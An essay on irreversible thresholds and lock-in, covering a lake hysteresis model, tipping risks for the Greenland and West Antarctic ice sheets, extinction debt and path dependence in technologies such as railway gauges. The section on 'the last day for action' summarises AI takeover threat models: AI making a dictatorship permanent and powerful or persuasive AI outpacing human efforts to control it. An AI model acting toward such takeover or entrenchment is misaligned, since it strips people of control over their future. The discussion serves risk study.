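# Recognising irreversible thresholds in civilisational change, and planning when one may already have been crossed

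## What an irreversible threshold is

In the study of long-run change, a threshold is a level or event beyond which a system moves to a different lasting state unless someone intervenes. The system may be an ice sheet, a fishery, a health service in an epidemic, or the political order of a civilisation. Some thresholds are irreversible, meaning roughly that the people who want to undo the change cannot. Ecologists, economists, historians and philosophers study these thresholds under names such as tipping point, lock-in and point of no return. The moment a system crosses a threshold can look much like the moments before and after it, so a society may lose the chance to change its course and find out only decades or centuries later, or never.

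### Crossing, effects and recognition

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, the economists Liski and Salanié (2026) describe a skater on thin ice. Going further and faster makes the outing more enjoyable, though each extra stretch adds less than the one before, and the ice keeps getting thinner. At some point a first crack appears, but the ice still holds, and the skater may turn back. Then the ice breaks, ending the outing, and the damage depends on how far the skater still is from shore.

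Liski and Salanié call the crack the triggering of the catastrophe and the break its occurrence. More generally, the crack is the crossing, the moment the system passes the threshold, whether or not anyone can see it. The break is the onset of effects, when the consequences become observable. A third date, recognition, is when informed people come to accept that the crossing has happened. A skater who hears the crack recognises the crossing straight away and has some time to act. But in the economists' formal model, the planner (their word for whoever is making the decisions) can observe only the break, like a skater who can't hear the ice and must decide whether to turn back without knowing if it has already cracked.

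In the model, a triggered catastrophe always arrives after a delay of unknown length, even if the skater turns back. The skater can still influence only the size of the damage. People can lose sight of this when they talk about it being "too late", because it can be too late to prevent an outcome and still early enough to make it much less bad.

Their main real-world example is the Greenland ice sheet. Warming beyond some unknown level would probably speed up its melting dramatically. The world may have passed that level in the 1970s, or may pass it in the near future, and nobody can yet tell which because melting lags well behind the build-up of greenhouse gases. Ecologists see the same kind of delay when species die out slowly after their habitats break up.

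People can fail to notice that a threshold has been crossed even when its effects begin at once, because they may not know that the effects are permanent. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) describes such a case, called "Secret lock-in", in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Lock-in is a state that sustains itself so strongly that it rules out the alternatives in practice. In the example, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life turns grim for the vast majority. A resistance forms, and people hope to see the regime fall within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Everyone else may rationally go on hoping until they die.

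People can also make the opposite mistake and believe a threshold has been crossed when it hasn't, because evidence of a lock-in may be misleading, as Greaves allows.

### Irreversible for whom, and by what means

Hardly any change is irreversible if the word means that nothing could possibly undo it. Greaves points out that even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put it back together down to the last atom. A more realistic example is a world dictatorship that is very likely to last until humans go extinct but has about a 1% chance of falling to a revolt. The strict definition would make that dictatorship reversible, which seems to miss nearly everything that matters about it.

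A usable definition of irreversibility must specify a group, the means available to it, and a period of time. A change is irreversible if the group could not undo it with those means in that time without sacrificing more than it could bear. The same change can therefore be irreversible for one group or period and reversible for another. The secret dictatorship is irreversible for its subjects, but presumably not for the inner core, who could dismantle it if they chose. The loss of an ice sheet that might regrow over many thousands of years is irreversible for anyone planning for the next century.

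It is harder to settle whether the means of reversal include the will to use them. *AI timelines and points of no return*, a 2025 essay, places a "soft" point of no return at the stage when people could in theory still switch off very powerful AI systems but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. Its author thinks this point is about as irrecoverable as a "hard" one and likely to come first. A commenter objected that "no return" is an odd term for this, since will can come back within a few years, for instance if voters who have lost their jobs to AI elect a government hostile to it. The author replied that the essay had put the point badly, and that it meant a state in which so much has been captured that no independent will to govern survives. This much stronger condition is necessary because a lack of will is irreversible only if something keeps the will from coming back. Anyone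 who claims that such a point has passed needs to explain what prevents its return.

### The last day for action

In the debate about AI, the distinction between crossing a threshold and seeing the effects came up over career advice. People who expected AI to take over the world soon reasoned that long career training was a poor choice, since the takeover might come before they could use the training. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that they should plan instead around the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could come years before the takeover itself.

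The essay, also published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, gives examples of how this might happen. In one, a laboratory has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, competitors are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. AI conquest might take years, but the outcome is no longer in doubt. In another, many narrower AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down, while safety research falls further behind. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but has made public debate so factional that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo credits the general idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had recommended attending to "the time of action" rather than the time of the disaster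 itself. The essay also concedes that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this loss may already have begun.

Zack M. Davis, in a comment on the essay, agreed that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but thought the essay had mistakenly treated the point of no return as a feature of the world when it exists only in a planner's reasoning. His example is a one-kilogram ball in free fall. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. Falling from rest, the ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb X units will work until X/9.8 seconds have passed. A net rated at 19.6 gives two seconds and one rated at 29.4 gives three. It would therefore be silly to look up the point of no return first and use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

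Davis also objected to the word "point", because influence over something as complex as the future of AI probably declines gradually. If it did vanish at one identifiable moment, that would be surprising and need explaining. A historian could therefore date a takeover but not the loss of the ability to prevent it. Anyone pessimistic about AI should think most of that loss has already happened. A little influence was lost when OpenAI was founded, a little more in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and some as far back as the ancient Greeks, who failed to discover natural selection.

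Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this but denied having made the mistake. The essay had been about what "we" can do from the start, where "we" means a group that has some influence now and might lose it. Past losses are irrelevant by definition, because Kokotajlo measures the loss against the group's current influence. Someone who had far more influence five years ago still has a point of no return ahead, when they lose most of the little they have left.

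Davis seems plainly right that a point of no return is relative to a group and its means, so a claim that one has passed is incomplete until it names both. Kokotajlo's advice still holds, since for any particular group with particular means, the chance to act will usually run out before the disaster arrives. But if the baseline is always today's influence, as in the reply, a group that has already lost almost everything will still find its point of no return in the future. That baseline suits a student choosing a career, but it doesn't help someone asking whether a society missed its chance a generation ago.

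Crossing a threshold is also different from passing the point of no return. A threshold exists regardless of what anyone is able to do. The point of no return is the last moment at which people can still get back to safety, so it depends on how fast they can act.

### Losing the future before feeling it

Philosophers who study existential risk define it partly by irreversibility. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk*, calls a risk existential if it could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth before its time, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's chances of a good future. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that "humanity" is not meant to exclude animals, the environment or whatever may succeed *Homo sapiens*.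 Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, writes that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. These include a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation continues in a terrible form.

Whether a threshold has been crossed does not depend on how much damage is visible. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) separates "endurable" harms, which may be hugely destructive but which people recover from or learn to live with, from "terminal" ones, which kill their victims or permanently cripple their prospects. One of its examples of a terminal harm to a single person is a life sentence. A prisoner may be in perfect health on the day the sentence begins and already have lost most of their prospects. If an event is an existential catastrophe because of the potential it destroys, then the loss happens at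 the crossing, and the suffering that follows is a consequence of it. Prevention therefore has to come before the crossing, even if things look peaceful for years afterwards.

Greaves proposes measuring humanity's "potential" by expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Take the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing, and freedom looked practically certain before the takeover. The takeover then cuts the expected value from almost 100 to 1. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, the takeover would have destroyed none of it, because a free future would still be possible, though very unlikely. On Greaves's measure, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests 90% as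 the fraction and would accept 50%.

Which of the three dates counts as the catastrophe depends on whose probabilities we use. If the probabilities follow what people know, expected value stays high throughout the secret dictatorship and collapses on the day somebody leaks the truth, so the leak would count as the catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is wrong, as most people probably would, because the leak only reveals a catastrophe that happened earlier. One repair is to consider what an event would cause and ignore what it would merely indicate, since learning about the lock-in does not cause it. Another is to use objective chances, of the kind John F. Kennedy had in mind when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The objective chance that a regime is permanent can be close to 1 even when nobody suspects it.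 Greaves leans towards the causal repair because objective chances depend on the level at which one describes the world, but both repairs date the catastrophe to the takeover rather than its discovery.

Permanence also matters in these definitions. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment. They die without descendants, and by 2200 life is back to normal. By expected value alone, that could be as bad as extinction, but it is a different kind of event because the future after 2200 is as open as it ever was. Anyone who wants the term to cover only lasting losses has to add permanence as a separate condition.

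Crossing an irreversible threshold can make the future better or worse. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt coined "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as an existential catastrophe would lower it. Greaves's past candidates include the origin of life, the appearance of intelligence and the industrial revolution; the settlement of space is a possible future one. If the 1% revolt against the dictatorship succeeded, it would also count. A planner who avoids every irreversible step will therefore avoid some disasters but may also forgo some of the best things that could happen.

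Liski and Salanié observe that someone who has to decide before the evidence is in could just as reasonably assume that the catastrophe is already on its way and prepare for it, or assume that it is not and concentrate on never triggering it. Because these assumptions often lead to opposite policies, they work with the probability that past actions have already crossed the threshold although no effects have appeared, which they call the legacy of the past. How large that probability can get depends on how long a crossing can stay hidden. Can a crossing go unrecognised for a long time, and if so, what should a planner do in the meantime?

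## How a threshold can be crossed before its effects appear

A system can cross a threshold and then barely change for a long time, and it takes neither secrecy nor complexity for this to happen. A single equation can produce it:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

A lake can be clear or murky. Here x measures how murky it is, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and h is a slow outside pressure, such as fertiliser washing in from farms. This is a toy model with arbitrary units, but many more realistic models behave the same way near their thresholds.

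### A lake with two states

When h is zero, the lake can rest at x = −1, 0 or 1. The clear state at −1 and the murky state at 1 are both stable. If a storm stirs up mud in the clear lake, the lake drifts back towards −1, closing nearly two-thirds of the remaining gap every half unit of time. The state at 0 is unstable, so if the water becomes slightly clearer or murkier, it will keep changing in that direction.

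As h rises, the clear state becomes a little murkier and the ridge moves down to meet it. They meet at x = −0.577 and both disappear when h reaches the threshold, about 0.385. Above that level the lake has only one resting point, the murky one, which by then is at about x = 1.15.

Once the lake has turned murky, bringing h back to just below 0.385 will not clear it, because the murky state remains stable until h falls below about −0.385. This need to push conditions back well past the point where the change began is called hysteresis. If h can't go below zero, because farmers can at most stop using fertiliser, ending the pollution will never bring the clear lake back. Restoring it would require another method, such as dredging the mud.

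Now suppose h rises just past the threshold and stays there, exceeding it by a small amount e. The clear state no longer exists, but the lake doesn't turn murky at once. Around x = −0.577 the terms of the equation almost cancel out, so x creeps upwards at a rate of only about e. If u is the distance from −0.577, the equation there is approximately

du/dt = e + 1.73u²

and the time the lake needs to get through this slow stretch is about π/√(1.73e). For an overshoot of 0.01 that comes to roughly 24 units of time, and for an overshoot of 0.0001 to roughly 239. The lake used to recover from a storm in a unit or two.

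The smaller the overshoot, the longer nothing seems to happen. During the middle four-fifths of the 239-unit wait, x changes by less than 0.05. Most of its total change of more than 1.7 happens quickly at the end. Until then, someone measuring the water would find it slightly murkier than before and might reasonably attribute that to the weather.

### Borrowed time

People can still undo the crossing during the wait. Although the pressure h has passed its limit of 0.385, the lake will clear again if they cut h to zero before x passes the ridge at 0. In Liski and Salanié's model, by contrast, a catastrophe always arrives once someone has triggered it.

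The marine biologist Terry Hughes and four colleagues call the interval between crossing a threshold and seeing its effects "borrowed time". James Cook University's *Humanity urged to use 'borrowed time'* (2012) reports that they thought it good news that many ecosystems take decades or even centuries to change state, since this gives people a chance to reverse the pressure, but they worried about whether anyone would use it. A sudden collapse often prompts a society to act, while a decline spread over generations tends to escape notice.

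Slow change can mislead scientists too. *Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries* (Hughes, Carpenter and colleagues, 2013) criticised researchers who had rejected the idea of planetary thresholds partly because they did not expect ecosystems to collapse suddenly and everywhere at once. At the end of the last ice age, land ecosystems took millennia to respond to the warming, and went on changing long after the ice sheets had melted. A smooth decline may therefore be a delayed response to a threshold crossed long before. When the change becomes obvious, people tend to blame a recent event, such as a very dry year, and miss the slow processes that had already weakened the system.

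A slow change doesn't rule out a threshold, but it isn't evidence for one either. Change at regional and global scales can look gradual over a human lifetime whether or not a threshold exists. Anyone who claims there is one needs other evidence, such as records of past shifts or a model of the feedbacks that would drive the change.

Delays can also arise without hysteresis. In 1994 Tilman and colleagues described an "extinction debt" among species that live in scattered patches of habitat and that die out in some patches while recolonising others. After people destroy part of the habitat, a species may remain common in what is left and still be doomed, because it can no longer found new populations as fast as it loses old ones. In their model the best competitors die out first, although they often look safest just after the destruction.

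Suppose a simplified version has only one species, which vanishes from 2% of its patches each year, and each occupied patch would found one new population every ten years if all the other patches were intact and empty. The species needs more than 20% of the original habitat to survive. If people clear 81% of the habitat, the species will eventually die out, but it will still live in about 30% of the remaining patches after a century and about 7% after five centuries. Restoring the habitat to a little over 20% at any time before the last population dies would save the species, so a long delay does not mean that a change is hard to reverse.

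### How far and for how long

How much borrowed time there is depends on the size of the overshoot and the speed of the system. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, considered a pressure that rises past a threshold, peaks and falls back again. The system returns to its original state if

d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is how far the pressure exceeds the threshold at its peak, t is how long it stays above the threshold, and d is a constant that reflects how quickly the system recovers from disturbances near the threshold. For the lake, d is about 6.9. A pressure that peaks 0.01 above the threshold can therefore stay above it for about 15 units of time, and one that peaks 0.0001 above it for about 152. Halving the time spent above the threshold makes an overshoot four times as large safe.

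The rule assumes that the pressure changes slowly and that the overshoot is small. For larger overshoots, the safe time shrinks faster than the rule implies, according to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024). Random shocks make the boundary even less clear. Ritchie and colleagues point out that such shocks can tip a system whose pressure never reaches the threshold.

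Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the idea to simple models of four parts of the climate. One was the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, which they assumed would eventually collapse if warming stayed above 4°C. In one run, warming overshot that level by only 1°C but took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the circulation collapsed. In another, warming overshot by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened sharply and then recovered.

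They also compared an ice cap, which responds slowly and has a threshold of 2°C in their model, with the Amazon forest, which responds fast and has a higher threshold. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to return to 1.5°C, the ice cap melted away and the forest survived. When warming peaked at 5°C but returned within 120 years, the ice cap survived and the forest died back. Fast systems therefore limit how high warming can safely peak, and slow systems limit the level at which it can safely settle.

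A slow system's point of no return lies beyond its threshold, and how far beyond depends partly on how quickly people can lower the temperature. Ritchie and colleagues concede that the technology for the fastest reductions may not exist. The temperature must also stay below the threshold for some time for the system to recover.

The results come from very simple models with thresholds chosen in advance, and the team treated each system separately, although one system's overshoot can put pressure on another. For example, meltwater from Greenland adds fresh water to the Atlantic, and *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) includes this interaction in its model. The scientist Steven Lade told Mongabay (2021) he worried that readers might wrongly take the findings as permission to do nothing about the climate for a century or more. Even in these models, the monsoon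 and the Amazon can withstand an overshoot for only years or decades.

### The ice sheets

Complete loss of the Greenland ice sheet would raise sea levels by about seven metres, and complete loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet by about five. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* concludes with high confidence that both have thresholds leading to irreversible collapse, and that both have been at risk since warming reached 1°C, if not before. But estimates of those thresholds range from below to above today's temperature, which is roughly 1.3 to 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level.

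The best estimate of the warming threshold for Greenland's ice sheet was once 3.1°C, with a range of 1.9 to 5.1°C. Researchers had estimated how much warming would make today's ice sheet lose more ice from its surface than snowfall adds. *Multistability and critical thresholds of the Greenland ice sheet* (2012) used a model that coupled the ice to the climate and found that this method consistently puts the threshold too high, because melting causes more melting as the surface sinks into warmer air and darker ground absorbs more sunlight.

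Later estimates are lower but still differ. Zeitz, Haacker and colleagues (2022) found in *Dynamic regimes of the Greenland Ice Sheet* that Greenland could become essentially ice-free with warming above 2°C. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot* uses a simplified model with a threshold at 1.52°C. Another model, in *Multistability and Transient Response of the Greenland Ice Sheet* (2023), has two thresholds, at 0.6°C and 1.6°C. If that model is right, the world has already crossed the first and is close to the second.

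Andernach, Kapsch and Mikolajewicz (2026), in *Stabilizing feedbacks allow for multiple states of the Greenland Ice Sheet*, looked at the volume of the ice instead. They ran ten simulations with greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels, each starting from a different amount of ice. The ice sheet settled at roughly its present volume, or at about 50%, 30% or 20% of its pre-industrial volume. They concluded that if the volume falls below a critical level, somewhere between 83% and 70% of the pre-industrial figure, at least half of the present ice will be lost for good, even if the climate returns to pre-industrial temperatures.

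This critical volume corresponds to the ridge in the lake model, while the warming thresholds correspond to h = 0.385. Greenland still has nearly all of its pre-industrial ice, so it could have passed a warming threshold and still be far from the ridge. That would leave a lot of borrowed time, but only for a society that could return the climate all the way to pre-industrial conditions. The team next plans to work out which temperatures would move the ice sheet from one state to another, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet*. Researchers also disagree about whether the loss would be permanent. In some older models of the ice sheet alone, the ice grows back completely under today's climate, though Andernach and colleagues argue that models without the main feedbacks probably overestimate regrowth.

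West Antarctica may be close to a threshold, or already past it. Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026) simulated 18 Antarctic drainage basins, raising the temperature step by step. Their paper, *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, puts the first threshold at perhaps as little as 1 to 2°C of warming, enough to cause the long-term collapse of about 40% of West Antarctica's marine ice. PIK's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) reports that the basins with the lowest thresholds, including the one that holds the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers, may already be past them. Space Daily's *Scientists say the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could collapse* (2026) describes an earlier modelling study that put the threshold at between zero and 0.25°C of further ocean warming.

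Even these figures may not be fixed. *The impact of Earth structure on Antarctic ice sheet tipping thresholds* (Wullenweber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) found that the threshold depends on the structure of the Earth beneath the ice and on the speed of warming. Fast warming can set off abrupt changes at lower temperatures than slow warming. This makes the overshoot rule harder to apply to Antarctica, because the rule assumes slow change.

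Sea-floor mud from off West Antarctica supports the models. Thwaites, Pine Island and neighbouring glaciers grind a mineral called kaolinite out of the bedrock and carry it out to sea. *Previous Doomsday Glacier Collapses Are a Warning for the Future* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that kaolinite almost disappears from the layers laid down in warm periods of the last 800,000 years, which suggests that the glaciers had retreated far inland. The world was then only 1 to 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, which makes it more believable that today's warming would be enough to cause such a retreat if it lasted. But those retreats took several thousand years, and the sea in front of the ice was 1 to 3°C warmer than it is now, so the mud doesn't show that the present warming has already been enough.

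Current measurements can't settle the matter either. Pine Island glacier has retreated a long way, but Carbon Brief's *Climate change has caused one-fifth of Pine Island glacier retreat* (2026) attributes only about 4 km of that to climate change. Between 2021 and 2023, Antarctica as a whole gained about 695 billion tons of ice, as much as it loses in five average years. WAMC's *Antarctic ice and tropical warmth* (2026) traces the gain to heavy snow caused by warm tropical seas. Someone with only those three years of data might have thought the ice sheet was recovering.

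Scientists differ in how confidently they say that tipping has begun. *Course correction needed quickly to avoid pathway to 'hothouse Earth' scenario* (Scientific Frontline, 2026) describes an analysis in which tipping "appears" to be under way in both ice sheets. *Polar 'tipping points' warning as global warming approaches 1.5°C* (Morrison, 2026) covers a November 2026 report in which polar researchers say only that tipping points "may have been crossed". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since several of the estimated ranges for tipping points include today's temperature.

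Later emissions will still affect how fast the ice is lost. Another report on the world's ice projects three metres of sea-level rise early next century if emissions continue as they are (Deccan Herald, 2025). If temperatures come back down, the same rise could take one or two thousand years, even with parts of West Antarctica past their thresholds.

There is less doubt about coral reefs, because the effects have already appeared. Warm-water corals were dying on a large scale when the University of Exeter and its partners announced in October 2025 that the world had reached its first climate tipping point.

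### Slow stocks in societies

Some things a society depends on can also look healthy long after the process that renews them has changed. China's fertility rate fell below replacement level in the early 1990s, but its population kept growing for about three more decades because so many people were still young. A trade whose members work for 40 years loses only about 2.5% of them a year after it stops taking apprentices, so customers may notice little for a decade or two. The trade can start training again until the last people able to teach have retired. Farmers can lose soil faster than it forms and still get good harvests until the remaining layer is too thin for the roots. A court keeps many of its old judges for years after the government changes how it appoints new ones.

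These examples are closer to extinction debt than to the lake, because they show how effects can lag but not that the new state would sustain itself. A shrinking population can grow again if people have more children, and a government can restore the old rules for appointing judges. To show hysteresis in a society, one would have to identify what sustains the new state, such as increasing returns, where each person who adopts an arrangement makes it more attractive to the next.

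The analogy is weakest where people anticipate what is coming, as with public debt. Suppose a government pays an interest rate two percentage points above its economy's growth rate, and the largest surplus it can sustain, before interest, is 2% of national income. It can then keep its debt stable only up to 100% of national income. At 101% it has crossed the threshold, but if nothing else changes, the debt will take 35 years to reach 102%, a long quiet period like the lake's.

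Lenders can do this sum too. If they become nervous and demand one more percentage point of interest, the most debt the government can sustain drops to about 67% of national income, its debt starts growing about fifty times as fast, and a crisis that seemed generations away is now close. But the government can also do the sum, and might raise taxes or the retirement age until it can sustain a debt of 101% after all. Unlike the equation in the lake model, a society's equation can change when people recognise a crossing, and their response may bring the effects forward or prevent them altogether.

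## How social arrangements become permanent

Increasing returns are the best-studied way for a social arrangement to sustain itself. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example. More than half the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces to primitive coal tramways near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge there and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, although a rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The railway opened in 1830 and became a model for other countries.

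Many engineers would now choose a wider railway gauge, but they don't think converting is worth the cost. The gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because new trains and track have to fit what is already in use, and each railway gains by matching its neighbours. Economists call such an outcome path-dependent, meaning it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on underlying conditions.

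### A lead that feeds on itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first drivers would choose more or less at random. Once one side happened to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers would choose it too. Nobody could predict which side would win, because an event as small as a dog running into the road might decide it.

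Arthur turned this idea into a model, which became widely known through a later article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for users. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. In the numerical version Puffert gives, the technology a person prefers is worth 10 to them at the start and the other is worth 8. Each technology then becomes worth 1 more for every ten people who have adopted it.

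At first everyone chooses their favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. But if A gets more than 20 users ahead, it becomes worth more than B even to people who naturally prefer B. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

A lead of 20 is therefore the threshold. On average, one of the technologies crosses it after about 440 users, when it has only about 52% of them, so the race still looks close in total market share. The choices of new users reveal the winner sooner, because ten people in a row would all choose A by chance only about once in a thousand times. However, this sign depends on the threshold being sharp. Arthur points out that if tastes vary more widely, people go over to the leader gradually as its lead grows, so there may be no single moment when the race ends.

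The crossing is cheap to undo just after it happens. When A leads by 21, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 per person would win back those who naturally prefer B. A hundred users later, it would take more than 10, and 10 is all that anyone's favourite was worth at the start. Arthur also warned that governments would find it hard to keep both technologies in use with subsidies, because a small subsidy doesn't help the trailing technology and a large one may eliminate the leader.

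All of this depends on increasing returns. When returns diminish, early accidents average out. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams, so a country that builds more of it has more reason to build something else.

### The urn

A Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of how early luck reinforces itself. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Mailler (2023) explains in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* that red's share of the balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

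The early draws account for most of the variance in the final share of red balls. After n draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely, so those draws account on average for n/(n + 2) of the variance. The first two draws account for half and the first ten for five-sixths. The next ninety add only about 15 percentage points.

An imbalance caused by luck is also much easier to reverse early on. If 9 of the 12 balls are red after ten draws, adding six blue ones restores the balance. If the proportions are the same after a thousand draws, it takes about 500 blue ones.

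People watching can't tell how much of an early lead will last. In a Polya urn, each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. *A note on Polya urns* (2025) proves that a colour which leads at the start may stay ahead forever. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, an observer can't tell after the first draw which of three outcomes will follow. Half the time, the colour drawn first keeps its lead for good. A quarter of the time it loses the lead but ends up ahead, and a quarter of the time it ends up behind.

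Mailler also describes a different way to produce the same results, which is to choose a bias at random, keep it secret, and toss a coin with that bias to decide the colour of each new ball. Early draws shape the outcome in the urn, whereas the coin's bias fixes it before the first toss. Yet every sequence of colours has the same probability under both procedures, so no one can tell them apart from a single run, however long.

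When one form of government comes to dominate a civilisation, we may not be able to tell from that civilisation's history alone whether the form won through early luck or had an advantage all along. Comparing several cases is more informative. Railways in different regions began with different gauges, for various local reasons, and where regions later standardised, Puffert finds that one of the earliest gauges always won. That pattern would be hard to explain if one gauge were simply the best.

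### Does lock-in preserve mistakes?

In a second example of Arthur's, everybody has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first users and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. If a hundred people adopt, and the values rise after every tenth adopter, they get 1,450 in total from A, when they would have got 1,750 from B.

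The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), objected that anyone who knew these numbers would have a reason to act on them. Someone who owned B could pay the first users to choose it and recover the money from later ones. On the simplest reading of the table, I calculate that about 90 in subsidies would be enough to establish B, for a gain of 300.

The mistake can last only if the people who know about it cannot profit from correcting it. If nobody knows about it, nobody could have avoided it.

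Delay makes the correction more expensive. Once a hundred people have adopted A, getting B established takes about 510 in subsidies.

Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing case in which a market mistake persisted even though correcting it would have been worth the cost. One popular candidate was VHS's victory over Betamax, which many people remember as the better video format. Betamax reached the market first, but VHS overtook it within a few years because its tapes ran longer. Another candidate was the QWERTY keyboard, but they cited studies in which the rival Dvorak layout was only 2 to 6% more efficient, too little to pay for retraining typists. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the figure at about 10%, according to Puffert.

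The economic historian Paul David, who had made QWERTY famous as an example of path dependence, replied to his critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000). He argued that lock-in means entering a state that a system cannot leave without an outside shock, and that such a state may be good, bad or no different from the alternatives. He also thought the critics' test left out a cost, because it counts staying put as efficient when escape is too expensive to be worthwhile, even though people might have avoided that expense by choosing differently at the start.

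Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about markets, since costly mistakes that someone could have profited from fixing do seem rare. But they set aside choices that were sensible at the time and turned out badly only later, which are the ones that matter for hidden thresholds. As David notes, the engineers who finished the first successful typewriter did not foresee touch-typing manuals, so they could hardly have designed the keyboard for touch typing.

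Margolis and Liebowitz's remedy also requires someone to own the better option, and nobody owns a form of government or a language. They wrote in 1998 that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

Britain's coal wagons show how much institutions can matter. The railways kept using very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as early as 1915. Puffert reports an estimate that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would have been small until most of the old wagons were gone. They were replaced only after the government nationalised both coal and the railways, so the arrangement was close to irreversible for the railway companies but not for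 the state.

### The last visit to zero

Some permanent changes have no threshold that anyone could watch for. Imagine a counter that starts at zero and tracks which of two factions is ahead. At each step it goes up by one with probability 0.55 and down by one with probability 0.45. Because it drifts upwards, it will eventually visit zero for the last time, and the same faction will stay ahead from then on.

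This last visit comes at step 99 on average, but the timing varies widely. It comes by step 44 in half of all runs, and after step 270 in about one in ten. Nobody can recognise the last visit when it happens, because whether it is the last depends on later steps. Each time the counter is at zero, there is a 10% chance that it will never return, regardless of how many times it has been there before.

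In Arthur's model, someone who knew everybody's tastes could announce the crossing as soon as the lead passed 20. With the counter, even complete knowledge of the rules and the history is not enough. All an observer can do is become more confident as the counter climbs. From a height of k, the chance that it ever returns to zero is

(0.45/0.55)^k

which first drops below 5% at a height of 15 and below 1% at a height of 23. The counter takes 150 steps on average to reach the first of these heights and 230 to reach the second.

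Observers who don't know that the probability of an upward step is 0.55 need longer to judge whether the counter will return to zero. They first have to rule out a probability of 0.5, because the counter would then be certain to return eventually from any height. They would need nearly 800 steps to have an 80% chance of ruling it out with a standard test at the 5% level. They must also assume that the probability will stay the same. Even a historian who dates a lock-in centuries later is partly forecasting that the losing side will not get another chance.

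### What keeps a crossing hidden

People are most likely to overlook a threshold crossing until the change is locked in if four conditions hold together. First, the change reinforces itself, so it becomes harder to undo while people are still deciding what they think of it. Second, no vote, battle or treaty marks the crossing and prompts them to assess it. Third, the effects appear late. Fourth, the alternatives disappear gradually, so for a long time people can cite them as proof that the choice is still open.

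Railway gauges met all four conditions. Each new line had a reason to match its neighbours, and no single decision set the gauge for half the world. Many early builders were thinking of local traffic, so the problems with mismatched gauges became clear only when long-distance traffic grew. Meanwhile, other gauges survived. North America had six in wide use by the 1870s, and Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own until 1892.

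If one of these conditions is missing, people have a better chance of noticing in time. Manufacturers and shops could follow the contest between VHS and Betamax in the sales figures, and many backed VHS because they expected it to win. But noticing isn't always enough. The effects of the small coal wagons were obvious for decades before anyone replaced them.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how people's reliance on AI could meet the same conditions. Each person saves effort by accepting an AI system's answers without checking them. If people don't discuss what they are doing and institutions set no standards, these individually sensible choices can together lower everyone's standards of evidence. The result is theoretical, and Hila treats such states as stable only until conditions change.

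### Lock-in for millions of years

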